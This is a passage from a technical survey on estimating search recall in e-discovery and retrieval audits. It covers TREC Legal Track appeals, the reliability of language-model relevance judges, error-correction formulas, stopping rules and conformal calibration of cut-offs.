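| Topic | Relevant messages in the sample that no team submitted, before and after appeals | Recall before appeals | Recall after appeals |
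|---|---|---|---|
| 201: prepay transactions | 72, then 1 | 4% | 78% |
| 202: transactions under an accounting rule | 41, then 3 | 16% | 67% |
| 203: financial forecasts | 10, then 0 | 16% | 86% |
| 204: destruction of documents | 18, then 3 | 14% | 76% |
| 207: football | 3, then 1 | 72% | 77% |

For topic 201, the assessors reviewed a sample of 1,927 messages that no team had submitted and marked 72 as relevant. Each sampled message represented 292 messages, so the teams appeared to have missed about 21,000 relevant ones. The Topic Authority upheld only one of the 72 judgments, and the estimated number of relevant messages in the whole collection fell from about 22,800 to 1,524, even though the teams' submissions had not changed.

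Appeals also raised the number of relevant messages that teams were credited with finding. On topic 204, the e-discovery company H5 appealed 234 of its 240 disagreements with the assessors and won 200. This raised the estimated number of relevant messages it had found from about 630 to 2,410. Another team, Applied Discovery, appealed nothing, but its recall rose from 12% to 30% because other teams' appeals corrected the judgments used to score everyone.

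The football topic changed least, probably because football is easy to recognise. On topic 206, about contacts with financial analysts, one of the two teams made no appeals and the other made few. The highest recall was 7.6%, and Hedin and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusions from the scores.

The track's Batch task, which had no appeals, shows how much uncorrected mistakes can distort estimates of recall. It used almost seven million scanned documents from tobacco companies. On one topic, new judgments in 2009 raised the estimated number of relevant documents from 95 to 26,404, and the estimated recall of a keyword query fell from 89% to 2%. Three documents accounted for more than 90% of the new total because each stood for about 8,000. Hedin and colleagues read the three and concluded that all were probably irrelevant.

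But appeals tended to correct mistakes in one direction. If the assessor had marked a message relevant and no team had submitted it, a team gained when the Topic Authority rejected it, because the team then had one fewer miss. If the assessor had wrongly marked a message irrelevant and every team had missed it, no team had a reason to appeal, because a correction would have lowered its own recall.

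The 2010 organisers checked for mistakes of this second kind. They sent the Topic Authorities 110 messages that no team had submitted and assessors had marked irrelevant, and four turned out to be relevant. Two of the four were among the 20 messages from topic 301. The organisers corrected the judgments on these messages but did not adjust the estimates for similar mistakes in the rest of the sample. Twenty messages are too few to give a reliable error rate, but even a rate of 1% would add about 4,000 relevant messages to topic 301 and lower the best team's recall from 24% to 20%.

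The figures after appeals also look more precise than they are. On topic 203, the Topic Authority overturned all ten judgments of relevance in the sample of messages that no team had submitted. The published 95% interval for the best team's recall, 77% to 96%, was calculated as though this made it certain that the full pool of unsubmitted messages contained nothing relevant. But a sample of 2,200 from that pool of 558,374 could contain no relevant messages even if the pool held as many as 760, in which case recall would be about 60%.

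### Did technology beat manual review?

The most influential use of the track's data was Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective*. It compared the best technology-assisted runs on the same five topics from 2009, four from the University of Waterloo and one from H5, with the first-pass assessors' judgments. Grossman and Cormack treated those judgments as a manual review of the whole collection and scored both the runs and the manual review against the final judgments after appeals.

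| Topic | Manual reviewers | Manual recall | Technology-assisted recall | Manual precision | Technology-assisted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Mostly law students | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| 202 | Mostly law students | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| 203 | Professionals | 25% | 86% | 12% | 69% |
| 204 | Professionals | 37% | 76% | 25% | 84% |
| 207 | Professionals | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
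| Average | | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

The technology-assisted runs did better on average than manual review and required people to read only a small part of the collection. Their advantage was much clearer in precision than in recall. The difference in average recall came from topics 203 and 204, and the manual reviewers had higher recall on two of the other three topics.

One objection is that Grossman and Cormack chose successful runs. Other teams also used software and did much worse. On topic 204, for example, the other two teams had recall of 20% and 30%. The word "can" in the article's title allows for this, but a lawyer who cites the article to support a different tool is claiming more than it shows.

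The manual review was also weaker than a well-run legal review. On two topics the reviewers were mostly student volunteers who judged about 500 documents each, and the only systematic check on their work was the teams' appeals. The organisers discarded one volunteer's entire batch on topic 201 because the volunteer seemed to have misunderstood the assignment. When Webber re-examined the 2009 data in 2011, he found that individual reviewers varied widely and that the best were about as reliable as the technology-assisted teams. Better selection and supervision might therefore have closed much of the gap.

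A more serious problem is that the teams helped shape the standard used to score them. Waterloo appealed between 56% and 95% of its disagreements with the assessors, depending on the topic, and H5 appealed 98%. The assessors could not respond. In 2009 the Topic Authorities also read the teams' written arguments, and every team that appealed won at least 70% of its appeals. In 2010, when the organisers withheld such arguments, only 38% of appeals succeeded. Cormack and colleagues suggest that the Topic Authorities may sometimes have missed details that an argument would have pointed out. The arguments may also have persuaded them to accept some weak appeals.

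The authors were not independent of the results either. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's runs, and Grossman was the Topic Authority for topic 204, where H5 used more than half of its ten hours of consultation. All this makes the size of the technology's advantage uncertain, although the assessors were probably still wrong about most of the 72 extra messages on topic 201, of which only one survived appeal. A fairer comparison would have given both sides the same right to appeal to a Topic Authority who did not know which side had made each judgment.

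## Errors in judging the sampled documents

The sampling bounds so far assume that the assessor judges every document correctly. When relevant documents are rare, wrongly marking even one in a hundred irrelevant documents as relevant can make a search look many times worse than it is. Overlooking relevant documents can make a search look more complete than it is. Language models are now cheap enough to judge thousands of sampled documents, and their judgments rank search systems in much the same order as people's do. But an audit estimates how many relevant documents a search missed, and a model whose judgments rank systems well can still get that number wrong.

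### How a 1% error rate inflates the number of misses

Suppose an auditor samples 10,000 documents from the claims agent's excluded pool, and 10 of them are relevant. The assessor catches 90% of relevant documents (the assessor's sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant ones (the false-positive rate). The assessor flags 9 of the 10 relevant documents and about 100 of the 9,990 irrelevant ones, for a total of about 109.

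The apparent elusion rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Scaled to the whole excluded pool, this gives about 2,170 missed documents instead of 200, and recall of 1.4% instead of 13%.

The same assessor would cause little error in the estimate if relevant documents were common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were relevant, the assessor would flag 4,550, only 9% too few. Human assessors also mistake irrelevant documents for relevant ones, as on the TREC topic where only one of 72 apparent misses was upheld on appeal.

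The simplest remedy is for an expert to re-read every document the assessor flagged. At 20 to 25 documents an hour, 109 documents take about five hours, and an accurate expert would reject the 100 false alarms and keep the 9 relevant documents. The auditor should mix in some unflagged documents so that the expert can't tell which ones the assessor flagged. Re-reading the flagged documents does not recover the one relevant document the assessor missed.

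### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditor knows the assessor's error rates, a formula can correct the estimate without any re-reading. Let θ be the true share of relevant documents, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The share the assessor flags is *p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used in epidemiology to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

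In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the true rate, 0.1%, but only because the inputs are exact. By chance alone, the number of flagged documents would usually fall between 89 and 129, and the auditor might also have the false-positive rate slightly wrong. The table shows how much either error changes the estimate.

| Documents flagged | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected number of relevant documents in the sample |
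|---|---|---|
| 109 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 89 | 1.0% | −12, so treated as 0 |
| 129 | 1.0% | 33 |
| 109 | 0.9% | 21 |
| 109 | 1.1% | −1, so treated as 0 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. To measure a rate of 1% to within a tenth of a point, an expert would have to judge about 38,000 irrelevant documents, almost four times as many as the sample contains. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 10 documents to 11.

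The correction also magnifies random error when an assessor barely distinguishes relevant documents from irrelevant ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/*J*², where *J* is the denominator, *s* − *f*. The paper also warns that if the judge's error rates differ between two models, correcting both with one shared set of rates can make the worse model look better. An insurer comparing two versions of its agent could make the same mistake.

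*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94 (3.2%). The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. That is reasonable when similar pairs are common. But in an elusion test with a true rate of 0.1%, the apparent rate would be close to 3.2%, so the estimate would often be zero even though the search had missed relevant documents.

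### When the assessor overlooks relevant documents

An assessor who is too strict to recognise some relevant documents is more dangerous to an overseer than one who raises false alarms, because nobody has a reason to recheck the missed documents. In the hypothetical lawsuit, the sample of unretrieved documents contained 30 relevant ones, and true recall was 91%. If the assessor recognises only 15 of those 30, estimated recall rises to 95% and the lowest plausible recall rises to 93%. The calculation is correct, but it gives a false guarantee because true recall is below that minimum.

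*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied model judges that check AI agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula can't fix this error, because it gives zero or less when *p* is zero.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound that does allow for overlooked documents. It requires a known minimum sensitivity, *s*_min, that holds for every relevant document the auditor might draw. If *U* is the usual upper confidence bound on the elusion rate, calculated from the documents the assessor flagged, then:

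missed documents ≤ *N*₀ × *U* / *s*_min

where *N*₀ is the size of the excluded pool. In the lawsuit, dividing by a minimum sensitivity of 50% lowers the guaranteed recall from 93% to 87%, which is safely below the true 91%. False positives can only raise *U*, so they make the bound more cautious but never invalid.

For the insurer, a clean sample of 3,000 documents gave an upper bound of 199 missed documents. If the judging has a sensitivity of at least 90%, the bound is 221. If the minimum is only 65%, the bound is 306, and the guaranteed recall falls from 13% to 9%.

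In practice the auditor has to estimate the model's minimum sensitivity. Suppose the model recognises 45 of 50 documents that an expert has confirmed as relevant, a measured sensitivity of 90%. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 78%. If the auditor splits the 5% risk of error equally between this estimate and the elusion sample, the bound rises to about 313 missed documents, and guaranteed recall is again 9%.

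The choice of those 50 documents matters more than the arithmetic. The relevant documents in the excluded pool are the ones that were hard to find, so an assessor tested on documents the agent retrieved will probably seem more accurate than it would be on the excluded pool. Documents that earlier searches missed and a person later found make a fairer test.

The bound also covers only the missed documents. To convert it into recall, the auditor needs to know how many of the retrieved documents are relevant, and false positives inflate that count. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require either a limit on the false-positive rate or expert-checked labels before anyone makes the conversion.

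### How accurately language models judge relevance

Raw agreement is misleading when most documents are irrelevant, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), a model graded the output of systems that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy. Its labels matched those of human assessors 82% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.47.

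Agreement was much lower in the 2025 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human labels for passages retrieved for 22 long, many-sided questions. Labels ran from 0 to 4, depending mainly on how many parts of the question a passage covered. The best model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, matched the human label 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. GPT-5 matched it 29% of the time, with a kappa of 0.10. One submission matched it 32% of the time but had a kappa of zero, no better than chance. The test is demanding because a label that is one step off counts as wrong, and it doesn't show how often the models rejected relevant passages outright.

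An auditor needs the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), a study connected with Microsoft's Bing, gives enough detail in its appendix to calculate both for one prompt. On 3,000 query-document pairs from TREC, human assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "not relevant" ones. The model therefore caught about 79% of the relevant documents and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

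The 94% is high partly because about two-thirds of those documents were relevant. With the same error rates and only 10 relevant documents in 10,000, the model would flag about 1,000 documents, 8 of them relevant. The false-positive rate would probably be lower in a real elusion sample, because TREC's assessors judge documents that search systems ranked highly, whereas most of an insurer's excluded pool has nothing to do with the claim.

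Newer models can still be too strict. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), which tests image-text matching, OpenAI's o3 accepted only 65% of the pairs that an expert accepted on one dataset. Lawyers have reported better figures for text. According to an article that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, early studies suggest generative AI can find over 95% of relevant documents. Because the range is so wide, an auditor has to measure sensitivity on the insurer's own documents rather than reuse a figure from another task.

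The direction of the error varies too. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) cites a study by Alaofi and colleagues as evidence that models mark too many documents as relevant. The study found that models tended to misjudge irrelevant passages that contained words from the query. An insurer's model might therefore wrongly flag an email about a "leak" of confidential data.

### Can model judgments replace human ones?

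The main evidence in favour comes from the 2024 TREC track. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) scored 77 sets of search results twice, once with human judgments on 27 topics and once with labels from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages. It compared the two resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

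The system rankings based on UMBRELA's judgments and on fully manual judgments had a tau of 0.93 when systems were scored by recall in the top 100 results, and 0.89 when they were scored by a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing systems. Adding human checks to the model's labels did not bring the rankings closer to the fully manual ranking. The 2025 track, which used a group of models, also found that rankings based on model labels closely followed the human ones.

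Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues against the practice in principle, although he also co-authored the 2024 study. In his view, judging relevance and searching are the same task, since both predict which documents are relevant. A score based on a model's labels therefore measures how closely a system's results match those labels. If a better system finds a relevant document that the model rejects, that document counts as a mistake. Soboroff also asks why anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance wouldn't use it as the search system.

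*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that the judging model might be too expensive to run on a whole collection, or might have information that the search system lacks. Soboroff accepts that the judge can have such information, for example when developers have trained it on human judgments for the same topics.

Cost is becoming a weaker reason to sample. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, o3 labelled 6,554 pairs for about $6. At that price, it could judge all 200,000 of the insurer's documents for about $180. Claim files are longer than captions and would cost more, but for a large claim, having a model read every document might still be better than sampling. Any remaining uncertainty would then come from the model's errors rather than from sampling.

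Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examine the 2024 results and point out that weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the two methods disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of pairs. However, only 27 topics had human judgments, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise.

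The two sides are mostly arguing about rankings, but an insurer needs to know how much its own agent missed. A model that is too lenient towards every system can still rank them correctly. In the 2024 study, UMBRELA marked about 110 passages per topic as highly or perfectly relevant, 31% more than the 84 marked by human assessors, despite the high tau.

Averaging over topics also hides errors that would matter for a single claim. On the measure that rewards good ordering, tau was 0.89 across all topics but averaged 0.55 within a topic. For recall, tau fell less, from 0.93 to 0.83.

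Some of these disagreements may be due to errors by the human assessors. For a question about high cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, and the model rejected it. No two people judged the same topic, so it is unknown whether the model disagreed with the assessors more than another person would have.

### When the agent and the assessor share a model

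The correction formula assumes that the assessor recognises the documents the agent missed as reliably as any others. This may be untrue if the agent and the assessor use the same model.

Suppose a store contains 100 relevant documents. Eighty describe a leak in ordinary words and 20 use the phrase "weeping joint", which the agent's model doesn't recognise as a leak. The agent finds 75 of the ordinary documents and none of the others, so its recall is 75%. The same model then assesses the excluded pool. It marks the 5 ordinary documents that the agent missed as relevant, but none of the other 20, so estimated recall is 75/80, or 94%.

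The assessor's overall sensitivity is 80%, but its sensitivity for the documents the agent missed is only 20%. Correcting with the overall figure raises the estimate of missed documents from 5 to about 6, but the true number is 25. An assessor with the same overall sensitivity whose errors were independent of the agent's would have recognised about 20 of the 25, and the same correction would have raised the estimate to about 25.

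Clarke and Dietz simulated a similar problem by using UMBRELA's labels both to re-order every system's results and to score the re-ordered results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with these labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judgments. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. The re-ordering did improve the results by human standards, but the scores based on UMBRELA's labels were much too high.

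Using a different model to judge the sampled documents may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that model judges significantly favoured search systems that also used language models for ranking. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay marking, found that models agreed with one another more than with human markers in almost every comparison. If models make similar mistakes, agreement between them is weaker evidence of a correct judgement than it appears.

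An assessor that uses the same model as the agent won't necessarily repeat all of the agent's errors. The agent never read most of the documents in its excluded pool. The model may omit the words "weeping joint" when writing a query but still interpret them correctly when it reads the plumber's whole report. Repeated errors are more likely for documents that the agent saw and rejected, because the same model would be making the same judgment again.

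If the auditor uses the agent's retriever to choose which passages of a long document the assessor reads, the retriever may leave out the same passage it failed to match for the agent. To prevent this, the assessor should read the whole document, and the auditor should draw the sample without using the retriever's scores. A human expert should also judge some of the documents the model rejects, since only those can reveal evidence that both the model and the agent overlook.

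### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) applies it to search. The model labels a large random sample. A person labels a smaller random sample from the same pool, which the model also labels, and the auditor uses the difference to correct the model's average:

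estimate = model's rate in the large sample + (human rate − model's rate in the small sample)

The method requires the small sample to be random and treats the human labels as correct, but it doesn't need a separate estimate of sensitivity or the false-positive rate.

Suppose a model labels 20,000 documents and flags 12.5% of them as relevant. An expert judges another 1,000 and finds 100 relevant. The model flags 90 of those 100 and 40 of the other 900, or 130 in total. It therefore flags 13% of the sample when only 10% is relevant, an overcount of three percentage points. Subtracting this from 12.5% gives a corrected estimate of 9.5%.

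Both samples contribute uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the model's labels divided by 20,000, plus the variance of the human–model differences divided by 1,000. This gives a 95% interval from 8.1% to 10.9%, compared with 8.1% to 11.9% from the human labels alone. Without the model, the expert would have to judge about 1,650 documents instead of 1,000 to get an interval as narrow.

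When relevant documents are rare, the basic method can make the estimate worse. In the sample of 10,000 where 0.1% of documents are relevant and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the model's mistakes are about ten times as common as relevant documents. The differences between the model's labels and the human labels therefore vary more than the human labels do. If an expert judges 1,000 more documents, the margin of error is about 0.65 percentage points with the model's labels and 0.2 without them. Both figures are rough because the normal approximation is unreliable with so few relevant documents. A later version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are unhelpful. This avoids most of the loss of precision, but the auditor then gains little from using the model.

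When relevant documents are rare, it is better to use the model to choose what the expert reads. In the sample of 10,000, the expert could read all 109 flagged documents and a random 1,000 of the 9,891 unflagged ones, which would take 44 to 55 hours. Suppose the expert confirms 9 of the flagged documents and finds nothing relevant among the 1,000. At 95% confidence, the unflagged documents could still contain up to 28 relevant ones, so the whole sample contains between 9 and 37. Because the model acts as a second search, the auditor also has to sample the documents it excludes.

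## Recall targets set in advance: stopping rules and conformal calibration

A searcher can choose a recall target in advance and design the search to meet it, rather than measuring recall afterward. One way is a stopping rule, which determines when reviewers reading through a ranked collection may stop. The other is conformal risk control, which uses past queries with known relevant documents to set how many documents the search returns for a new query.

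A stopping rule based on sampling can certify that a single search met its recall target, but someone has to find relevant documents for that search at random, which takes many judgments when such documents are rare. Conformal risk control needs no new judgments for each search, but it guarantees recall only on average over many searches.

### Stopping after finding enough of a random sample

In many TAR reviews, people read the top-ranked documents in batches, and the software re-ranks the rest after each batch. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, use a random sample to decide when this cycle should end:

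1. Before the review, assessors judge randomly drawn documents until they have *r* relevant ones.
2. Other reviewers carry out the review as usual.
3. The review stops when it has found *j* of the *r* sampled documents.

For a recall target *t* and confidence 1 − α, *j* is the smallest number for which:

Σ C(*r*, *k*) *t*ᵏ (1 − *t*)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 1 − α, summed from *k* = 0 to *j* − 1

Suppose the target is 80% recall and the sample contains 14 relevant documents. When the review reaches 80% recall, each of the 14 has an 80% chance of having been found, so the chance that all 14 have been found is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. A review that continues until it has found all 14 will therefore stop below 80% recall at most 4.4% of the time.

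Each row of the table gives at least 95% confidence of reaching 80% recall. The last column shows the average recall at which such reviews would stop in a large collection.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Average recall at stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |

A small sample makes the review overshoot its target, which adds many judgments because the last relevant documents tend to be far apart in the ranking. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 news articles. On one topic, the worst of 100 trials with 14 relevant documents in the sample required about 152,000 judgments. On another, the worst trial with 14 required 14 times as many judgments as the worst with 30. But the smallest sample required the fewest judgments for a topic on Algeria, where only 0.24% of the articles were relevant and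 finding each relevant document for the sample meant judging about 410 irrelevant ones.

Requiring all 14 also means that if an assessor marks even one irrelevant document as relevant, the review may have to continue almost to the end of the collection to find it.

The rule is practical for a lawsuit in which 10% of the documents are relevant, because assessors can find 158 relevant ones by reading about 1,600. It is impractical for the insurer, because if the store holds 30 documents relevant to the kitchen claim, assessors would have to read about 90,000 randomly chosen documents to find 14 of them.

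### Why stopping at the first good estimate falls short

Reviewers often estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. With 30 relevant documents in the sample and a target of 80%, they would stop after finding 24 of them. But actual recall at that point averages 77% and is below 80% about 61% of the time.

The recall estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Reviewers who keep checking it are likely to stop when it is too high, so the recall they report is biased upward.

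Lewis and colleagues prove this with a simple case. All *N* documents in a collection are relevant, the target is 50%, and the reviewers stop when they have found half of a random sample of *n*. Their average recall is then:

½ × *n*/(*n* + 1) × (*N* + 1)/*N*

This is below 50% whenever the sample is smaller than the collection. For a sample of ten from a large collection, it is about 45%, even though the reviewers estimate exactly 50%. The quantile rule avoids the problem because it fixes *j* before the review begins, at a value that already allows for chance.

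Some teams instead draw a fresh sample of the unread documents each time they think they are finished. This does not solve the problem, because each new sample gives the search another chance to pass by luck. The same happens when a team repeatedly repairs a search and audits it again.

### Sampling the unread documents until the target is safe

Researchers writing systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question, also need to know when to stop screening documents. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes that reviewers first read the documents that software ranks highest, then sample randomly from the unread ones.

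Suppose the reviewers found *a* relevant documents before switching and have found *k* more in *n* random draws. For recall to be below the target τ, the unread documents must have included at least this many relevant ones when the random draws began:

*K* = ⌊(*a* + *k*)/τ − *a* + 1⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The reviewers use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the chance of drawing *k* or fewer relevant documents if there were *K*, and stop when that chance falls below 5%.

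In one of the test datasets, the software had found 45 of 47 relevant papers, and 5,029 papers remained unread. With a target of 95%, *K* was 3. Ruling out three relevant papers among 5,029 takes about 3,200 random draws if none are relevant, and more if any are. In another dataset, with 240 relevant papers, *K* was 13 and 3,369 papers remained unread, so about 700 draws with no relevant papers would be enough.

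Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran the rule 100 times on each of 21 datasets. It missed the 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. The failure rate was below 5% partly because some runs had already reached the target before the random draws began. In simulations that always began below the target, the rule stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. The researchers did not correct mathematically for the rule's repeated testing, but these results suggest that this did little harm.

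### Heuristic rules

Heuristic stopping rules need no random sample, but they don't guarantee that a review reaches its recall target. One popular rule is to stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, this saved 41% of the reading but missed the 95% recall target in 39% of runs. A large unread pool can still contain many relevant documents after a run of irrelevant ones, just as it can when the elusion rate is low.

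Under another rule, reviewers estimate the total number of relevant studies from a small sample at the start and stop when they have found that many. *When to stop reviewing* gives an example in which five of 100 sampled studies are relevant, so the reviewers expect 500 in a collection of 10,000. But the 95% interval runs from about 160 to 1,130. They will stop too early if the estimate is too low, and may read the whole collection if it is too high. For a collection of 20,000 documents with 500 relevant ones, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that even with a sample of 1,000, reviewers would miss a 95% recall target 48% of the time and read everything 29% of the time.

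*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) compared heuristic rules in 450 simulated reviews of news articles. The table shows some of its results for a recall target of 70%. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the target and the recall at stopping, in either direction. Cost is relative to the cheapest review that would have met the target, and includes the extra reading needed if the rule stopped too early.

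| Rule | When the review stops | Typical error (percentage points) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | Relevant documents turn up much more slowly than before | 18 | 2.4 |
| Budget | A similar slowdown, after a minimum amount of reading | 18 | 4.0 |
| "2399" | After 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found | 26 | 3.8 |
| Low-yield batch | At most 20 of the last 200 documents are relevant | 50 | 13.7 |
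| QuantCI | The software's relevance probabilities imply enough recall, with a safety margin | 21 | 2.4 |

The knee and budget rules had an advantage because they were designed for a 70% target. Yang and colleagues' QuantCI works for any target, but it relies on the same kind of self-estimate that was often badly wrong in the TREC Learning task. A version of QuantCI without the safety margin tended to overshoot the target on easy topics and undershoot it on hard ones.

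An agent that stops when its searches turn up nothing new is also using a heuristic rule, which is weak if all its queries use similar words.

Overseers often cannot tell which stopping rule a search used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published evidence reviews in which software had excluded records without a person reading them, and 57 of them did not state a stopping rule.

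### Choosing a cut-off from past queries

Suppose the insurer has 200 past claims for which experts have listed the relevant documents. It wants to know how far down the search ranking it must go on a new claim to miss no more than 10% of the relevant documents on average.

For each past claim *i* and cut-off λ (the number of documents the search returns), let the loss *L*ᵢ(λ) be the share of the listed documents that the search misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest cut-off that satisfies:

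*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R̂*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *R̂*(λ) is the average loss on the *n* examples, *B* is the largest possible loss, which is 1, and α is the highest acceptable expected loss. For 200 examples and α = 0.10:

(200/201) × *R̂* + 1/201 ≤ 0.10, so *R̂* ≤ (20.1 − 1)/200 = 0.0955

If returning 2,000 documents misses 9.8% on average and returning 2,500 misses 9.4%, the insurer has to return 2,500. Fewer examples require a larger safety margin. With 20 examples, the average loss must be at most 5.5%. With fewer than nine, no cut-off satisfies the formula, so the search must return everything.

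To see why this works, suppose the insurer also knew the relevant documents for the new claim and chose a cut-off with an average loss of at most 10% over all 201 claims. If the claims are of the same kind ("exchangeable", in statistical terms), the new one is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its expected loss is at most 10%. The insurer doesn't actually know the new claim's loss, so it assumes the worst possible value, 1. This can only raise the cut-off, and returning more documents never increases the share missed, so the expected loss is still at most 10%.

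The guarantee holds however poor the search engine is, but a poorer engine has to return more results. On BrowseComp-Plus, even the better search method would have had to return more than 1,000 results per query to meet a 90% target.

The insurer can also choose a loss closer to what matters for its decisions, such as 1 if the retrieved documents leave some requirement of the decision without evidence and 0 otherwise. The chosen cut-off could then leave the evidence incomplete in at most 19 of the 200 examples, and the chance of incomplete evidence on a new claim would be at most 10%.

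The loss must never rise as the search returns more documents. The error rate of the agent's answers does not meet this condition, because extra documents can distract the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the formula can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise. They suggest replacing the loss at each cut-off with the highest loss at that cut-off or any looser one. This restores the guarantee but may require a much longer list. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees from the stability of the method that picks the cut-off.

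Agents that search repeatedly may not meet this condition. If the claims agent receives more results from its first query, it may write a different second query or stop sooner, and end up with fewer relevant documents. A guarantee for one ranked list therefore doesn't automatically cover the agent's whole search.

### Recall targets in recent systems

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) calibrated a filter that removes irrelevant snippets after retrieval. They scored each snippet's relevance by embedding similarity or by asking GPT-4o, and set the threshold using snippets already labelled relevant. The filter met its targets on two test collections. On one of them, with a target of keeping 90% of relevant snippets, the embedding version removed 35% of the text and the GPT-4o version removed 58%. The answers' quality score rose from 0.69 to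 0.70.

Uncalibrated filters did worse than calibrated ones. Keeping the top 30 snippets for each query removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. The calibrated guarantee, however, covers only the filtering stage, not relevant snippets that the search never retrieved.

*ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) sets recall targets for multi-step queries on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. A query might ask for drugs that interact with proteins involved in heart problems. Each step can lose correct answers, so the researchers first tried dividing the acceptable loss equally among the steps. For three-step queries with a 90% target, this gave 97.6% recall but only 23% precision. ConRAD instead adjusts the thresholds for all the steps together.

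Across the tests, ConRAD's recall was never more than 4.6 percentage points below its target. Horchidan and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the limited number of queries and the coarse grid of thresholds. For each type of query, they used 2,000 examples to calibrate the thresholds and another 2,000 to choose among strategies. The computation took up to about an hour and a half. They suggest the method could extend to retrieval-augmented generation but did not test this. ConRAD excludes queries with an unlimited number of repeated steps, so it would not directly fit an agent that decides when to search again.

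A system that looks only for supporting passages could confirm that a leak was sudden and never show the insurer the plumber's report to the contrary. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) calibrates separate sets of supporting and refuting passages. If any of the retrieved passages support a statement, there is a chosen probability that the supporting set will contain at least one of them. The same holds for refuting passages and the refuting set.

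They tested this on VitaminC, which pairs factual statements with different revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs. One statement says there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. The system correctly put a revision giving 40,625 cases in the supporting set and one giving 40,627 in the refuting set. With 2,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the sets included a supporting passage for 92.1% of the statements that had one, and a refuting passage for 92.9%. The supporting set contained 3.3 passages on average, and a little under half of them actually supported the statement.

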